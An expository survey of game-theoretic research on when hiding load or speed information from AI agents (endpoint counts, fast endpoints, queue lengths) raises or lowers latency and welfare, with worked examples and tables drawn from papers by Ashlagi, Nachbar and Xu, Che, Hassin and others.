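Many agents will not know how likely each number of competitors is. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, in *Resource Selection Games with Unknown Number of Players*, assume that agents know only the largest number that could be present, and that each minimises its worst-case cost. In a safety-level equilibrium, every agent does this given what the others do. Latency never falls as more agents arrive, so the worst case for any agent is that everyone is present. Each agent therefore behaves as it would if it knew that the maximum number were competing.

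Suppose one endpoint takes k seconds when k agents use it and another takes k + 4 seconds. Five agents are present, and the known maximum is nine. The agents cannot communicate, so the equilibrium to find is one in which they all choose an endpoint at random with the same probabilities.

If the five agents know how many they are, all of them use the first endpoint and wait 1 + 4 = 5 seconds. An agent that moved to the other endpoint would also wait 5 seconds, so nobody gains by leaving. If they do not know the number, they act as if there were nine of them, and each chooses the first endpoint with probability 3/4. An agent would then expect to wait 1 + 8 × 3/4 = 7 seconds at the first endpoint and 5 + 8 × 1/4 = 7 seconds at the other, so it has no reason to prefer either. But only four others are present, so the true expected waits are 4 and 6 seconds. The average is 3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 6 = 4.5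 seconds, half a second less than if the agents had known the number. Every agent gains equally because all of them use the same probabilities.

The gain comes from agents overestimating the number of competitors, which offsets their selfishness. On the fast endpoint in Pigou's example, a planner counts twice the delay that a selfish agent does. With linear latency, an agent that believes it has twice as many competitors doubles the congestion part of its estimate, so it chooses as the planner would. In the worked case, agents imagine eight competitors when there are four.

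In the model, overestimating by more than this never makes average latency worse than it would be if agents knew how many were present, as long as there are enough agents for informed ones to use every endpoint. The choice probabilities are linear in 1/(n − 1), where n is the assumed maximum, so with k agents present the average latency is a quadratic function of 1/(n − 1). It is lowest at n = 2k − 1, where the probabilities are halfway between those for a known number k and those for an infinite maximum. Latency is therefore the same at these two extremes and lower everywhere between them. In the worked case, a maximum of 25 would give an average latency of 4.72 seconds, and the average approaches 5 seconds again as the maximum grows. A provider with a million registered agents, of which a thousand are active, would therefore gain almost nothing if its agents prepared for the full million.

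The requirement that enough agents be present matters more. With the same maximum of nine, the outcome depends on how many turn up:

| Agents present | Average latency if they know the number | Average latency if they prepare for nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 6 | 5.75 |
| 9 | 7 | 7 |

A lone agent that prepares for eight competitors needlessly uses the slow endpoint a quarter of the time. A provider could avoid this loss by revealing the number of agents when it is low, but agents could then infer from silence that the number is high.

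In *Two-terminal routing games with unknown active players* (2009), Ashlagi and colleagues extended their analysis to agents that can split their traffic among endpoints, as a large customer with many requests can. Such an agent already takes into account the delay that its own requests cause one another, so less waste remains to correct. On parallel endpoints with linear latency, and again with enough agents present, hiding the number of agents helps only if the maximum possible number is below k(k + 1) − 1, where k is the number actually present. For five agents this limit is 29, and above it hiding the number does harm. Even within the limit, the gains can be tiny. When two of three possible agents share endpoints with latencies x and x + 1, hiding the number lowers each agent's cost from 1.444 to 1.438. The paper defines the value of ignorance as the difference between the costs, not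 their ratio, and leaves open what happens with curved latency functions.

Meir and Parkes (2014), in *Congestion Games with Distance-Based Strict Uncertainty*, reach a similar conclusion for negligibly small agents. Each agent sees a reported load on every link but believes the true load could be up to r times as high, and plans for that case. With affine latency, the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 at r = 1 to exactly 1 at r = 2, where the agents' caution works like an ideal toll. It rises again at higher r. For a pair of endpoints like Pigou's, the worst case returns to 4/3 at r = 4 and reaches 2.3 at r = 8. Caution does the most harm under light load, when agents avoid a fast endpoint that has room for them. Meir and Parkes point out that a designer cannot choose r, since it reflects what the agents believe.

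### Hard capacity limits

Hiding the number of agents can reduce costs far more when an endpoint fails outright above some load. *The Value of Ignorance about the Number of Players* (Alon, Meir and Tennenholtz, 2013) shows this with a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which people decide whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if it is not too crowded. In terms of inference, n agents choose between a fast endpoint and a backup. The backup always costs 2. The fast endpoint costs nothing with up to n − 2 users, 1 each with n − 1 users, and a very large amount M each if all n use it. Almost always, exactly one agent, chosen at random, is absent, but with probability 1/n³ all n are present.

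If the agents know that n − 1 of them are present, they all use the fast endpoint. Each has a cost of 1, compared with 2 on the backup, so the total is n − 1. If they do not know how many are present, one agent must always use the backup, because otherwise they would all risk a cost of M. The other agents stay on the fast endpoint, which then has at most n − 1 users and never costs more than 1.

In most cases, one agent incurs a cost of 2 and the others incur none. About one time in n, the absent agent is the one that would have used the backup, and the others incur a total cost of n − 1. The expected total is therefore about 2 + 1 = 3. With 100 agents, hiding how many are competing cuts the cost from about 99 to about 3.

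Alon and colleagues also prove that when each agent picks one resource, hiding the number of agents can improve the total by at most a factor of n. In their example, hiding it improves the total by a factor of about n/3. In a variant where each agent is present independently of the others, the improvement is of order n/log n.

The example relies on strong assumptions. The agents have to agree on which of them always uses the backup, although that agent is worse off so that nearly everyone else can benefit. If they chose at random, sometimes nobody would use the backup and sometimes several would. The penalty M must also be larger than about n³, or a million for 100 agents, because otherwise the agent on the backup would take the risk and switch.

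The gain from hiding demand also depends on the size of the agents. In this game, a single agent can raise the fast endpoint's cost from 1 to M. But if agents are negligibly small, the fast endpoint's latency rises continuously with load, and the backup's latency is fixed, hiding demand never helps, however steeply latency rises. If uninformed agents use the backup at all, both endpoints must have the same expected latency, so everyone expects to wait as long as the backup takes. Informed agents never wait longer than that, because they can switch to the backup whenever the fast endpoint is slower. If uninformed agents never use the backup, informed agents can still do at least as well.

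A provider can also release part of the information through a threshold signal, which reveals only whether at least a certain number of agents are present. For example, if each of four agents is present with probability 1/2, agents who receive the message "more than two" can infer that three are present with probability 4/5 and all four with probability 1/5. Alon and colleagues prove that, for some pairs of endpoints, hiding everything barely helps, while the right threshold signal reduces the cost by a factor of order n/log n compared with full information. With such a signal, agents can use an endpoint freely when it has plenty of room, but they can't tell how close it is to its limit when it is nearly full. An overload error such as Anthropic's code 529 is a crude signal of this kind, although it arrives only after the provider has rejected a request.

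### Why the results differ

Either policy can be better for the same endpoints, depending on how agents deal with uncertainty. Take again the latencies k and k + 4, and suppose that the number of agents is equally likely to be anything from one to nine. The figures below average over all the agents present.

| Agents | Probability of choosing the first endpoint | Average latency |
|---|---|---|
| Know the number | 1 with up to five agents, falling to 0.75 with nine | 5.44 |
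| Know only the odds | 0.875 | 5.67 |
| Prepare for nine | 0.75 | 5.33 |
| Follow the best fixed probability | 0.69 | 5.29 |

Hiding the number of competing agents raises latency by 4 per cent if agents know how likely each number is, and lowers it by 2 per cent if they prepare for the worst case. Agents that know the probabilities expect an average of 5.3 competitors. This estimate is correct, but they remain as selfish as before and can no longer adapt to the actual number. Cautious agents assume eight competitors, which is closer to the 10.7 they would have to assume to behave as a planner who cannot see demand would want.

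The agents in the El Farol game know the odds but still act cautiously, because when overload costs more than n³, even a 1/n³ chance of it outweighs everything else in the expected cost. This doesn't happen with affine latency, where one more agent adds the same delay whether the endpoint is nearly empty or nearly full. A hard limit can therefore produce the caution that Ashlagi and colleagues had to assume.

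For AI agents, both conditions depend partly on how their software handles failure. An agent with a deadline has reason to plan for the worst case, while average latency matters more for one working through a long queue of tasks. Retry rules also change the effective shape of the latency function. Overload does little harm to an agent that can immediately send a refused request to another endpoint, but an agent that has to wait through several growing intervals faces something closer to the penalty M.

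## Hiding which endpoint is fast, from all agents or from some

A provider usually knows before its customers when one endpoint is running well and another has slowed down, perhaps because of a hardware fault. An agent that cannot tell the two apart may avoid both and use a third whose speed is predictable. It gives up the chance of a quicker answer, but the agents on the fast endpoint face less congestion.

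### How ignorance can shorten the wait

*The Power of Signaling* (Nachbar and Xu, 2020) gives an example with a road network, which translates easily to endpoints. Half of the agents connect directly to a shared endpoint that takes x seconds when it carries a share x of the traffic. Each of the other agents has a reserve endpoint that always takes 1 second, and can also reach the shared endpoint through either of two gateways. One gateway adds no delay and the other adds 2 seconds, and each is equally likely to be the faster one.

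If the provider reveals the good gateway, the shared endpoint is never slower than the reserve, so all the traffic goes there. Everyone waits 1 second and the total cost is 1. If the provider says nothing, a gateway adds 1 second on average and the shared endpoint takes at least another half second, so the agents with a reserve use the reserve. They wait 1 second, the same as with the information, while the directly connected agents wait half a second instead of 1. The total cost is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4, and the value of ignorance is 4/3.

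The saving in this example depends on the sizes of the two groups. If a share d of the agents connects directly, the average delay without information is d² + 1 − d. This is lowest at d = 1/2, where the uninformed agents happen to divide traffic as a planner would. With d at 10 or 90 per cent, hiding the good gateway reduces the delay by only 9 per cent. The bad gateway must also add more than 1 second, because otherwise the agents with a reserve would take the risk.

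Hiding can help even if every agent can reach every endpoint directly. Take Pigou's two endpoints, one with a latency in seconds equal to the fraction of agents using it and one that always takes 1 second, and suppose they swap latencies at random. Informed agents all go to whichever endpoint is currently fast, and wait 1 second. Uninformed agents have no reason to prefer either endpoint, so they divide equally. Half of them wait half a second and the rest wait 1 second, so the average is again 3/4 of a second.

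### The most that hiding can save

With affine latency, no policy can save more than the quarter saved in these examples. The price of anarchy limits the gain from partial messages and private signals as well as from silence, because no message can help agents do better than a planner who knows the state. Nachbar and Xu prove this limit for every game in which players minimise non-negative costs, not only congestion games.

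The bound also means that the gains from different kinds of message do not multiply. If silence already lowers total latency by the full factor of 4/3, private signals cannot lower it further. The possible gain is larger when latency functions are steeper. When the shared endpoint's latency is x¹⁰, the price of anarchy is about 3.5, and hiding the good gateway lowers total latency by that full factor if 79 per cent of the agents connect directly.

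### The loss has no limit

In the earlier example of two endpoints, one of them broken, the loss from hiding grows without limit as the broken endpoint gets slower. Informed agents all use the working endpoint and wait 1 second, as a planner would have them do, so the price of anarchy is 1 and hiding cannot shorten the wait. Nachbar and Xu cite an example by Massicot and Langbort in which the price of anarchy is 4/3 and the loss from hiding is still unlimited.

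A timeout limits the wait in practice. An agent that gives up after T seconds and then tries the other endpoint waits 1 + T/2 seconds on average. With a 10-second timeout, the average is 6 seconds, still six times as long as with full information.

When the endpoints trade places, hiding which one is fast can either shorten or lengthen the average wait. If the slow endpoint always takes s seconds instead of 1, uninformed agents still divide equally, so their average wait is 1/4 + s/2 seconds. Informed agents fill the fast endpoint until it also takes s seconds, or all use it if s is 1 or more.

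| Slow endpoint (seconds) | Average wait, full information | Average wait, no information | Value of ignorance | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.67 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.25 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1 | 50.25 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

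Hiding which endpoint is fast helps only if the slow one takes between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. Rare failures can also cancel the savings from ordinary days. If the slow endpoint normally takes 1 second but takes 100 seconds on one day in 200, hiding saves a quarter of a second on each of 199 days and loses about 49 seconds on the other, almost as much as it saved in total. A provider could keep most of the benefit by hiding ordinary differences in speed but announcing outages.

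### Why informed agents overreact

The table shows that the two policies can perform equally well even when both do worse than a planner. This is common with affine latency. Suppose that one endpoint takes x + b seconds, where x is its share of the traffic and b is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the other takes half a second plus its own share. The first endpoint's share is then as follows.

| | When b = 0 | When b = 1 | Average wait |
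|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.969 |
| Full information | 75% | 25% | 1 |
| No information | 50% | 50% | 1 |

Informed agents move twice as much traffic to the faster endpoint as the planner would, because they ignore the delay they cause there, while uninformed agents move none. Both outcomes are equally far from the planner's division of traffic, so the extra cost is the same, since it depends only on the square of that distance.

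*On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (2025) proves this equivalence of full and no information for affine delays when agents use every route under both policies. A related theorem in *Public Signals in Network Congestion Games* (2022) covers cases where some routes are unused. It shows that no public signal is better than full information when delays are affine with only their constants uncertain, and all agents share one origin and destination in a series-parallel network.

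A provider with interchangeable endpoints therefore gains nothing by hiding which one is fast if a fault only adds a fixed delay. Neither example in which hiding saved a quarter meets these conditions. In the gateway example, the agents start from different places. In Pigou's example, swapping the endpoints changes how steeply each one's latency rises with load, as well as its fixed delay.

### Telling only some agents

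Since fully informed agents shift twice as far as they should, the provider can correct the shift by informing fewer of them. Suppose a quarter of the agents in the example learn the value of b. They all use the first endpoint when b is 0 and the second when b is 1, while the remaining agents split equally between the two. The first endpoint then gets 62.5 per cent of the traffic when b is 0 and 37.5 per cent when b is 1, as the planner would want. Informed agents wait 0.875 seconds on average and the others wait 1 second, as they did before.

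If the provider informs more than a quarter of the agents, the average wait rises again, and at half it is back to 1 second for everyone. Between a quarter and a half, an uninformed agent would still gain by learning the value of b, but its gain would be smaller than the delay it caused others. *Effects of Information Heterogeneity in Bayesian Congestion Games* finds the same two thresholds in a model of two roads where an incident makes one road's delay rise more steeply with traffic. Total delay stops falling at the first threshold, and the informed drivers' advantage disappears at the second. For some roads, the two thresholds coincide.

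They coincide in a numerical example in Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar's *Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games*. Two routes have the same fixed travel time. Traffic on the second route adds a delay of twice its load. On the first route, the added delay equals the load in normal conditions and three times the load during an incident, which happens a fifth of the time. When hardly anyone knows about incidents, the average added delay is 0.64 for an informed driver and 0.82 for an uninformed one. As more drivers are informed, the delay rises for informed drivers and falls for uninformed ones, until both reach 0.77 when 4/15 of drivers are informed. Informing more drivers doesn't change either delay. Full information here does as well as a planner who minimizes total travel time, because when the fixed times are equal, drivers who each choose the fastest route for themselves also minimize the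 total.

Wu and colleagues prove that part of this pattern is general. An uninformed group never has a lower cost than an informed one, whatever their sizes. The advantage of having a piece of information also never grows as more agents get it, because agents with the same information make the same choices and crowd one another.

### A message for a random half

Private signals can save much more than the 3 per cent in the example with b. In the second example from Nachbar and Xu, every agent can choose among three endpoints. One of the first two takes x seconds and the other takes 2, and each is equally likely to be the fast one. The third is a reserve that always takes 1 second.

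No public signal improves on a total cost of 1. Suppose a message leaves all agents believing that the first endpoint is the fast one with probability p, where p is at least 1/2. The second endpoint then has an expected latency of at least 2p seconds, so it is never better than the reserve. If a share x of agents use the first endpoint, its expected latency is p·x + 2(1 − p). If everyone used it, this would be 2 − p, which is at least 1 second. Agents therefore use it until its expected latency reaches 1 second and the rest use the reserve, so everyone expects to wait 1 second whatever the message was.

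The provider can instead tell a randomly chosen half of the agents which endpoint is fast and tell the others nothing. The informed agents use the fast endpoint and wait half a second each, while the uninformed agents stay on the reserve and wait 1 second. The average wait is 3/4 of a second, the lowest that a planner could achieve.

The uninformed agents know that a fast endpoint with spare capacity exists, but they have no reason to leave the reserve. An agent that guessed which endpoint was fast would wait 0.5 seconds half the time and 2 seconds otherwise, for an average of 1.25 seconds, compared with 1 second at the reserve. If uninformed agents could guess right more than two times in three, their average wait from guessing would fall below 1 second and the arrangement would fail. It therefore works only if the slow endpoint is slow enough to deter guessing and agents cannot easily find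 out which endpoint is slow.

The provider could recommend an endpoint to each agent instead of describing the state. Game theorists call a recommendation obedient if the agent receiving it expects no other choice to be better. Obedient recommendations can produce any outcome that private signals can produce in equilibrium, so a designer needs to consider only obedient recommendations. Here the provider would recommend the fast endpoint to half of the agents and the reserve to the other half. An agent advised to use the reserve learns nothing about which of the other endpoints is fast.

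Private signals also help when the provider doesn't know how many agents read its messages. *Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation* (Zhu and Savla, 2020) studies a population in which only some agents receive messages. For parallel links, it identifies a class of private policies whose lowest achievable cost never rises as more agents receive messages. The provider can give the additional recipients recommendations that leave the overall division of traffic unchanged. Public messages don't allow this, and the paper gives examples in which total cost rises when too many agents receive them.

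### Telling agents about more endpoints

An agent may also be unaware that an endpoint exists. This is common because an AI agent can usually send requests only to the endpoints listed in its configuration. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) ask whether learning about more routes can leave a group of users worse off.

It can, as one of their examples shows when restated in terms of services. A task has two stages. Service A or B can do the first, C or D can do the second, and E can do both. A large group with 3.25 units of traffic knows about B, C and E, while a small group with 1 unit knows about A, D and E. The large group then learns about A.

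| Service | Latency at load x | Load before | Load after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x/2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B | x + 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| C | 4x/3 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| E | x | 2.5 | 2.75 |

Before the change, every agent waits 2.5 seconds. Once the large group learns about A, its members stop using B, and more of them take the two-stage route because A is quicker. This slows A down, so the small group switches from A and D to E. Both E and the route through A and C then take 2.75 seconds. Every agent waits 10 per cent longer, including those that received the new information.

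The ordinary Braess paradox cannot occur in this network, because the network is series-parallel, but the informational version is harder to rule out. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that it is impossible for every choice of latency functions only if the network consists of one or more parts in series, where each route through a part has at least one link that no other route uses. Parallel endpoints meet this condition, as would the two-stage task without service E. If all other users already know every route and the last group then learns them all too, the informational paradox cannot occur in any series-parallel network.

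A group that learns about additional interchangeable endpoints therefore never ends up worse off, but other groups can. In Pigou's example, suppose that half of the agents know only the fast endpoint and half know only the slow one. The first half waits 0.5 seconds and the second half waits 1 second, for an average of 0.75 seconds. If the second half learns about the fast endpoint, its members move there until that endpoint also takes 1 second. Their own wait is still 1 second, but the first half's wait has doubled.

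With affine latency, the total delay is still at most 4/3 of the lowest total a planner could reach by sending each group only along routes it knows. This limit does not hold for each group separately, since the first half's wait doubled. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the paradox to be hard to rule out on real roads because few road networks meet the condition that would exclude it, but they leave open how often real latency functions would produce it.

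### Limits of designed signals

Bhaskar, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games*, study public signals on general networks with linear latency. They prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for choosing a signal can guarantee total latency within a factor smaller than 4/3 of the best signal's. Publishing everything already guarantees a factor of 4/3, so no efficient algorithm can improve on its worst-case guarantee.

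The proof relies on beliefs acting like tolls. If a broken link takes an enormous time L to cross, agents who believe a link is broken with probability q add q·L to its expected latency, just as they would add a toll. Choosing what agents believe therefore amounts to choosing tolls, and earlier work had shown that the best tolls are hard to approximate when tolls count as a cost.

A provider that considers only full information and silence can easily calculate the cost of each and pick the option with the lower cost. Nachbar and Xu point out that, because this rule is easy to compute, the hardness result implies that it can't always come within a factor smaller than 4/3 of the best public signal.

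These results concern worst-case networks, and the problem is much easier with a handful of parallel endpoints. Zhu and Savla formulate the design of private signals for polynomial latency functions as an optimisation problem that existing software can approximate. For two links with affine latency, the simplest level of the approximation is exact.

#### Keeping to the rule

Most of this work assumes that the sender commits to a rule for its messages before it sees the state, and that everyone knows the rule. A provider that chose each message separately could be tempted to break the rule. For example, in Griesbach and colleagues' network with two chains of tools and a converter, the best rule is to announce "busy" whenever demand is high and half the time when demand is low.

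At low demand, agents who hear "busy" avoid the converter and wait 0.7 seconds, while agents who know the true demand all use it and wait 0.85. The provider could therefore reduce delay each time demand is low by announcing "busy". But if agents expect this, the announcement is uninformative, and the expected total rises from 0.655 to 0.665, the same as when agents have no information.

A provider that wants to minimise total delay does not face this temptation when it sends the message to a random half of the agents, because doing so already achieves the planner's optimum in both states. A provider with other aims is harder to trust. For example, if the reserve ran on cheaper hardware, the provider might send more than half of the agents there, and no agent could tell from its own recommendation whether the draw had been fair.

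Private recommendations can also work better when agents commit in advance to following them. In a third example from Nachbar and Xu, full information leads to a cost of 1, and private recommendations cannot improve on this if each agent checks every recommendation before following it. If agents must instead decide in advance whether to follow all recommendations or none, they choose to follow all, because they do better on average with the recommendations than without them. The cost then falls to 3/4. People might find it hard to keep such a commitment, but an operator can write it into an agent's software.

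#### Sharing and unequal treatment

A private signal stops working if the agents that receive it pass it on. In the example where a random half of the agents are told which endpoint is fast, let λ be the share that know. Informed agents wait λ seconds and the others wait 1 second, so an uninformed agent gains by buying the signal as long as λ is below 1. A small agent that sells it loses almost nothing from the extra congestion. The signal therefore spreads until every agent has it, and the average wait returns to 1 second.

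*Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games* lets travellers choose their information service, though it does not model resale. Travellers switch services until they all have the same expected cost. In the paper's numerical example, this switching does no harm because the total cost is lowest when expected costs are equal. When the saving depends on keeping some agents uninformed, switching removes the saving.

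Agents run by the same operator can share messages without a market. If the provider picks agents at random and one company runs a hundred of them, at least one will almost certainly receive the message and can pass it to the rest. To prevent this, the provider would have to pick whole accounts instead, which makes the unequal treatment easier to notice.

In this example, no agent is worse off than with full information, but half the agents wait twice as long as the other half. If the groups were redrawn at random for every request, each agent would wait 0.75 seconds on average in the long run. A fixed division would give some customers a permanent advantage over their competitors.

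#### Recommendations that work in every equilibrium

Even if obeying the recommendations is an equilibrium, there may be others in which agents ignore them and do worse. *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2026) shows that many congestion games have no such worse equilibria. If each small agent chooses one endpoint and every latency strictly rises with load, any set of private messages leads to exactly one equilibrium division of traffic. If some latencies are flat, or agents combine several resources, equilibria may differ in who goes where, but all have the same expected total cost.

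One of their examples, about firms deciding whether to enter a market, can also describe endpoints. If x is the share of traffic sent to an endpoint, the endpoint takes x seconds normally and 1 + x seconds when it is degraded, which happens a quarter of the time. The alternative always takes 1 second. Every public signal leads to an average wait of 1 second. A planner would send half of the traffic to the uncertain endpoint when it is normal and none when it is degraded, for an average wait of 0.8125 seconds.

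Agents would not follow recommendations based on the planner's division. A degraded endpoint with no traffic takes 1 second, the same as the alternative, so an agent told to avoid the endpoint would risk nothing by using it anyway and might find it working normally.

Under the best recommendations that agents will obey, the provider divides the agents into four equal groups. It sends three randomly chosen groups to the uncertain endpoint when that endpoint works normally, and one when it is degraded. That one group raises the degraded endpoint's latency to 1.25 seconds. An agent told to stay away considers the two conditions equally likely, so it would expect to wait (0.75 + 1.25)/2 = 1 second at the endpoint. This is no less than at the alternative, so the agent gains nothing by disobeying. The average wait is 0.875 seconds, which achieves two-thirds of the planner's saving.

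The guarantee depends on latency never falling as more agents arrive. Koessler and colleagues also analyse a platform whose value rises as users join, then falls when it gets crowded. It has three equilibria even without any uncertainty, and the best recommendations are guaranteed to produce the desired outcome in only one of the equilibria they create. Inference servers can behave similarly when agents begin their requests with the same instructions, because each agent may benefit from text that another has already cached.

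## Hiding the queue from agents that can wait or give up

In the cases so far, every agent had to send its request somewhere, and load information affected only which endpoint it chose. Many agents can instead postpone a request or drop it. An agent that summarises old documents can use a half-price batch service such as OpenAI's, and an agent about to double-check a minor detail can skip the check. For these agents, load information affects how many requests arrive as well as where they go.

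Total delay is a poor measure for agents that can give up, because it would be zero if they all did. Economists instead use welfare, which here means the value of completed tasks minus the cost of waiting, per unit of time.

### Visible and hidden queues

Naor (1969), in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, studied a queue whose length everyone can see. Agents arrive at random at an average rate λ, and one server completes u tasks per unit of time, first come, first served. A completed task is worth R more to the agent than postponing or dropping it, and each unit of time in the system costs the agent C. An agent that finds k others there expects to spend (k + 1)/u in the system, including its own service, so it joins if

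R ≥ C(k + 1)/u.

The number of agents in the system therefore never exceeds n, which is Ru/C rounded down to a whole number.

Edelson and Hildebrand (1975), in *Congestion Tolls for Poisson Queuing Processes*, analysed the same system with the queue hidden. Agents know the rates but not the current length. If they join at rate x, each spends 1/(u − x) in the system on average, the same latency as in the earlier queueing examples. If that is worth the reward even when everyone joins, everyone does. Otherwise, agents join at random with a probability that makes the average gain zero:

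R = C/(u − x), so x = u − C/R.

With a service rate of 1, a reward of 5 and a waiting cost of 1 per unit of time, agents join a visible queue if they find at most four others in it. They join a hidden queue at a combined rate of at most 0.8. If agents arrive at rate 2, each joins the hidden queue with probability 0.4. Those that join wait 5 units of time on average, so their expected waiting cost equals the reward and welfare is zero.

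For the visible queue, Che (2026), in *Dynamic Market Design*, gives the probability that k agents are present as ρ^k / (1 + ρ + … + ρ^n), where ρ = λ/u. While k agents are present, the server produces value at rate uR and the agents together pay Ck. With ρ = 2 and n = 5, welfare is

(2 × 4 + 4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 16 × 1 + 32 × 0)/63 = 0.83.

If a provider turned agents away whenever two were already present, welfare would rise to (2 × 4 + 4 × 3)/7 = 2.86, the highest value any queue limit can achieve.

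| Arrivals at rate 2 | Tasks completed per unit of time | Average time in the system | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden queue | 0.80 | 5.00 | 0 |
| Visible queue | 0.98 | 4.16 | 0.83 |
| Limit of two | 0.86 | 1.67 | 2.86 |

The hidden queue completes fewer tasks than the visible one and makes agents wait longer. Agents that cannot see the queue often stay away when the server is idle, and some join when the wait is already too long to be worth it.

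Under light load, the two policies differ little. At an arrival rate of 0.5, all agents join the hidden queue because the average time in the system is only 2, and welfare is 0.5 × (5 − 2) = 1.50. Showing the queue raises welfare to 1.56 because agents then stay away in the rare cases when five others are present. The best limit, three agents, would raise welfare to 1.60.

### Why showing the queue helps, and why it is not enough

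Showing the queue never lowers welfare when identical agents face a single first-come, first-served queue at a fixed price. If only some agents join when the queue is hidden, their average gain is zero, and so is welfare. When the queue is visible, nobody joins at an expected loss, so welfare cannot fall below zero. In other settings, more information can leave everyone worse off, as Hassin and Haviv also note in *To Queue or Not to Queue*.

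If all agents join the hidden queue, it behaves like a visible queue with no limit on its length. Che proves that any limit above n lowers welfare. The additional agents lose more by waiting than they gain from their tasks, and they make later arrivals less likely to find a short queue. An agent that sees a long queue and leaves therefore helps others as well as itself. In the routing examples, by contrast, informed agents crowded whichever endpoint was fast.

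A visible queue is still too long, because an agent that joins ignores the delay it causes for later arrivals. In the example, the fifth agent in the system just breaks even, but it lengthens the wait for agents that arrive while it is there. One or two agents are present 86 per cent of the time with a limit of two, but only 10 per cent of the time when agents decide for themselves whether to join.

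A provider cannot hold agents to the limit of two just by telling them less. Suppose it announces "busy" whenever two or more agents are present. If agents always stayed away when they heard "busy", the queue would never exceed two, so an agent that heard it would know that exactly two were ahead. It would expect to wait 3 for a reward of 5, and would join. Che describes an exception, from Anunrojwong, Iyer and Manshadi, where some users don't mind waiting and join however long the queue is, so "busy" can mean a queue long enough to deter the others.

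Otherwise the provider has to refuse requests or charge for them. A fee of 3 per request would produce the limit of two in a visible queue, since an agent third in line would lose by joining. *Optimal Queue Design* (Che and Tercieux, 2023) shows that, under a mild condition, the best design caps the queue, serves agents in order of arrival and tells them nothing beyond a recommendation. When the aim is to shorten the queue, the gain comes from the cap. In the example, agents admitted under the limit of two would join even if they could see the exact length.

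An operator can also limit entry without seeing the queue, as a company might when its agents are the only users of a rented endpoint. At an arrival rate of 2, admitting agents at random with the best probability gives welfare of 1.53. *Using memory to control admission to unobservable queues* (Hassin and Ravner, 2026) shows that blocking entry for a fixed time after each admission is better, because it spaces requests out. By the paper's formula, blocking for about one average service time raises welfare to 2.11.

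The right fee or cap depends on the arrival rate, the reward and the cost of waiting, which a provider may not know. *A Characterization of Universally Optimal Queueing Regimes* (Scarsini and Shmaya, 2024) studies service rules that don't have to be adjusted to these values. The best known, proposed by Refael Hassin in 1985, always serves the newest arrival first, even if that means interrupting another task. The agent at the back then delays nobody by staying, so it gives up exactly when a planner would want it to. Scarsini and Shmaya prove that every rule that needs no such adjustment must sometimes interrupt a task in progress. Hassin's rule is also easy to game, as Che notes, because an agent can leave and rejoin to regain its priority. A program could do that by cancelling its request and sending it again.

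### When only some agents see the queue

Hiding the queue from some agents can raise welfare if others still see it. *Efficient ignorance* (Hu, Li and Wang, 2018) models one group that sees the current queue and another that knows only the long-run average wait. In the model, when demand is far enough above capacity, welfare is always highest with some agents uninformed. When demand equals capacity, under a mild condition, the number of completed tasks falls once more than 58 per cent of agents are informed.

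In the running example with arrivals at rate 2, welfare peaks at 0.90 when about 94 per cent of agents see the queue, compared with 0.83 when all do. At that share, the informed agents alone keep the queue so long that the others expect no gain from joining and stay away. Having more informed agents adds to the congestion, but with fewer, uninformed agents start to join, sometimes when the queue is already too long.

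The gain from hiding the queue from some agents grows with the overload. At an arrival rate of 4, welfare is 0.33 if everyone sees the queue and again 0.90 if 47 per cent do. Withholding information from about half of the agents acts as a crude limit on entry, and achieves less than a third of what the limit of two would. It also works only if uninformed agents know that the average wait is too long. Wang writes in *Is information ignorance a strength?* that under light load, informing more agents always raises welfare.

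### What the provider earns

A provider that is paid a fixed price per request wants to complete as many as possible, however long they wait. At an arrival rate of 0.5, it completes all 0.5 requests per unit of time with the queue hidden and 0.492 with it visible, so it would rather hide the queue. At a rate of 2, it would rather show the queue, because it then completes 0.98 instead of 0.80. It would never choose the limit of two, which earns it 13 per cent less than a visible queue.

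Hiding can also draw agents into a queue they would otherwise avoid. Suppose agents arrive at rate 1, the service rate and waiting cost are also 1, and the reward is 1.5. An agent that sees one ahead of it expects to spend 2 units of time in the system, so it leaves. In an example from Che, the provider reveals only whether fewer than two agents are present. An agent told that there are fewer than two expects to spend 1.5 units and is just willing to join. The provider completes a third more requests than when agents can see the queue, but welfare falls from 0.25 to zero.

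The comparison changes if the provider can also choose its price. Hassin and Ravner explain that in a hidden queue, the fee that maximises the provider's income also maximises welfare, because the provider collects all the value and agents gain nothing. Edelson and Hildebrand found that when agents value their time differently, the income-maximising fee can be higher or lower than the welfare-maximising one. In a visible queue, a provider may set a price so high that too few agents join. The table gives two cases for identical agents with the same service rate and waiting cost of 1. Welfare includes the provider's income.

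| | Queue | Best price for the provider | Income | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 5, arrival rate 0.5 | Hidden | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| | Visible | 4.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Reward 10, arrival rate 0.75 | Hidden | 6.84 | 4.68 | 4.68 |
| | Visible | 8.00 | 4.54 | 4.86 |

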